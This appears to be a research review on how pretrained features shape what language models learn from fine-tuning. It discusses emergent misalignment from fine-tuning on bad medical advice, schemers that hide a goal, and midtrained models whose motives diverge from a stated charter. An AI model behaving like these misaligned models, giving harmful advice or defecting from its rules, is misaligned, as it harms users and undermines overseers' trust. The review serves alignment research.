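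Further experiments show that what models learned from fine-tuning depended more on their internal features than on their predictions. Yang and Park trained two poor models to reproduce a good model's layer 5 activations on ordinary pretraining text, and continued this training during fine-tuning. The two models' accuracy on mixed examples rose to 28 and 27 per cent. Training them to reproduce the good model's predictions instead made their predictions more similar to its own, but left accuracy at about 7 per cent. Two models can therefore agree closely on the data and still learn different rules from the same later examples.

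A kernel of pretrained features explains much of this, but not all. Weights moved less during fine-tuning in the models that generalised well (r = −0.40 between total movement and accuracy). When Yang and Park penalised changes to the layer-5 activations, many of the models that generalised poorly could no longer fit even the ordinary fine-tuning examples. Without the penalty, they had fitted those examples by changing their features, which a fixed kernel can't do.

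Kernel regression with each model's own tangent kernel would test whether the pretrained features alone predict its score. To test posterior sampling, researchers could continue pretraining from good and poor models with a method that samples the posterior. If both groups eventually contained the same proportion of good models, the original differences would be compatible with ordinary posterior variation. If the proportions still differed after the sampler had run long enough to move between solutions, the training path would affect which solution a model reaches.

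Yang and Park reproduced the transfer of features in public Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. The models had to answer two-step questions about invented people after learning each step separately. For the weakest 160-million-parameter model, copying deep-layer activations from a stronger seed raised accuracy from 22 to 40 per cent. Accuracy was 26 per cent when the training target was the model's own earlier activations. Copying early layers did not help. Nobody knows whether copying deep layers helps as much in frontier models.

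Early training can also have a consistent effect across seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies a short stage of synthetic data before ordinary pretraining, using three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. The effect on each category of downstream task went in the same direction in all three seeds, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. Because the early stage adds data, a posterior could also explain a lasting effect. Moving the synthetic data to the end, or mixing it evenly into pretraining, would show whether its position matters.

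### A narrow and a general solution to the same data

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow domain can make it behave badly in unrelated domains, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before the effect was first published had not expected it. (Edward Turner is not Alex Turner, the critic of counting arguments.) In a later research update, *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy* (2025), Turner and Soligo asked why fine-tuning tends to produce this broad misalignment rather than bad behavior confined to the training domain.

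Researchers fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. At least two solutions fit such data: a narrow one that gives bad advice only on medical questions, and a general one that behaves badly on almost anything. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general solution. The model gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general, non-medical questions.

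Adding good advice from other domains did not reliably produce the narrow solution. General misalignment still appeared when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. Reducing that share to a twelfth removed the general misalignment but also nearly all the bad medical advice. Turner and Soligo produced the narrow solution by penalizing KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original chat model on questions from other domains. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, a model could also seem to give no misaligned answers, but scaling up its fine-tuned weights revealed general misalignment that the penalty had only suppressed.

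They compared the two solutions in three set-ups, all of which changed layer 24 of a 48-layer model. One added a single trainable vector to the layer's activations, and the others used LoRA with rank 1 and rank 32. They made three measurements:

- For efficiency, they multiplied the fine-tuned weights by a range of factors and measured the training loss at each size. The general solution usually needed a smaller change to reach its best loss, and that loss was lower than the narrow solution's.
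- For stability, they replaced the fine-tuned weights x with √(1 − ε²) x + εy, where y is random noise perpendicular to x. The narrow solution deteriorated faster as ε increased in all three set-ups.
- They also continued training the narrow solution without the KL penalty. It reverted to the general solution in both the vector and the LoRA set-ups.

The experiment demonstrates a bias towards solutions that fit the data well with a small, robust change to the pretrained model. The general solution also had a lower training loss, so this is not a pure case of inductive bias. One explanation from the discussion under the post is that a narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and cross-entropy severely penalises the occasional miss. A commenter doubted this because language models are good at recognising medical questions. Another thought it was generally easier to change a model's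 personality than to teach it an arbitrary condition, such as giving good answers only when given a password.

A kernel of pretrained features can explain the preference. Suppose fine-tuning can move along two directions. Moving by a along the first changes behaviour on every question by 10a, and moving by b along the second changes behaviour on medical questions only, by 2b. These numbers are invented. To change medical answers by 1, training must satisfy

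10a + 2b = 1.

In the kernel regime, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest a² + b², which is a = 0.096 and b = 0.019. Behaviour on other questions then changes by 0.96, almost as much as on medical ones. The purely narrow solution, a = 0 and b = 0.5, requires the parameters to move about five times as far. If pretraining has made general misbehaviour easy to produce, fine-tuning on medical examples alone will produce it almost everywhere.

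The simple model doesn't account for the reversion if it uses squared loss, because gradient descent would stay at a = 0 and b = 0.5 once it had fitted the target. With cross-entropy, the loss can still fall after that point, and its gradient points mostly along the first direction. Further training would therefore add general misbehaviour, which matches the direction of the observed change. By Hebbar and Hubinger's criteria, the narrow solution isn't a stable cluster, and the experiment suggests low path dependence in the choice between these two solutions.

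The noise test also resembles a local volume estimate, but the low-loss region lies among small changes to a pretrained model rather than among random networks. Repeating the comparison on models pretrained on different text would help to distinguish a random-network prior from a pretrained kernel as the explanation. A random-network prior gives no reason to expect the preference to depend on the text, except as further data, whereas a pretrained kernel predicts that it should depend on which behaviours the text has linked. Computing the tangent kernel before fine-tuning would be a more direct test.

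*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) provides some evidence that pretraining matters. It used pairs of datasets that differed only in one flipped fact, and found that training a model on facts it didn't believe could cause misalignment. The same false fact could also cause different amounts of misalignment under two framings, depending on how much the model still believed the truth after training. A prior over random networks contains no such beliefs, so pretrained features are the more natural explanation. A useful control would be to give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about an invented fact, then fine-tune both on the same examples.

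None of these models was a schemer. The fine-tuning data openly rewarded bad answers, so the models had no reason to hide a goal. Their preference for the general solution may be evidence about conditional behaviour in fine-tuning, but a schemer would have to develop its condition for defecting without any examples of defection.

### Two motives for the same examples

Some experiments address the problem of learned goals more directly by using training data that fits two motives. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if they have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution. In an early example, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses to illustrate goal misgeneralisation, a video-game agent learned to go to a coin's usual location.

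Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, controlled how models generalised from fine-tuning by adding a midtraining stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, they trained models on synthetic documents about the values the models should have. In a toy example, one model was trained on documents that attributed its cheese preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. Both then received the same fine-tuning data about cheese, but each generalised according to the values in its own documents.

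Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this kind of control on models with up to 110 billion parameters. The models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. They could follow a charter of rules that never mentions cost, or choose the cheapest crew, which the paper calls the Coin motive. The largest model was trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers with one motive or the other, then on general instruction data, and then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

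On new voyages where the motives conflicted, the model trained on Charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The model trained on Coin documents chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured the opposite motive lowered the first model's rate to 13 per cent and the second's to 46 per cent.

The models had the same architecture and fine-tuning data, so a random-network prior combined with the fine-tuning data alone can't explain the difference between Charter and Coin. A posterior could explain it if the midtraining documents also count as data. A simpler explanation is that midtraining left the models with different features and associations, which can make the same examples strengthen different motives. To test this, researchers could take a model just before fine-tuning and compute the gradients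 for a Charter answer and a Coin answer on a voyage where the two motives conflict. They could then compute the inner product of each with the gradients on the ambiguous examples. If the kernel explains the result, the larger inner product should predict which motive fine-tuning strengthens.

Changing the order of training would test the other accounts. One model could be trained on the documents before the examples, another on the examples first, and a third on both mixed together. Posterior sampling would produce each motive at the same rate in all three cases. Any difference in those rates would be evidence against posterior sampling and for an effect of the training path, including its effect on the kernel.

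The large effect of 164 conflicting examples doesn't distinguish the accounts. If each example is nine times as probable under one motive as under the other, together they provide about 520 bits of evidence, enough to overturn a very strong prior. Under gradient descent, the conflicting examples also have a disproportionate influence, because the ambiguous ones produce little further gradient once the model fits them.

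Asking the model about its motives also revealed little. The two versions of the Charter model discussed and endorsed the charter at similar rates, although one usually followed it and the other usually didn't. Midtraining also had less effect where later training gave no demonstrations. In a separate test, the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter model.

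The method of fine-tuning mattered too. In a 26-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples left the Charter version 34 points more likely to follow the charter than a control. Reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task, without written reasoning, reduced the difference to 8 points, and both versions came to prefer Coin. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word before choosing the cheapest crew. The course of training explains this result more easily than a fixed prior does, because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so early choices influence later updates. One way to test this would be to train a second model on a fixed record of the answers and rewards from one reinforcement-learning run. If the second model kept its original motive, the difference would probably be due to the first model's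 feedback from its own choices.

Most of these conditions used a single seed. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), comparisons across seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Baines and colleagues also describe one study in which the effects of midtraining survived reinforcement learning and another in which they tended to disappear during training for reasoning.
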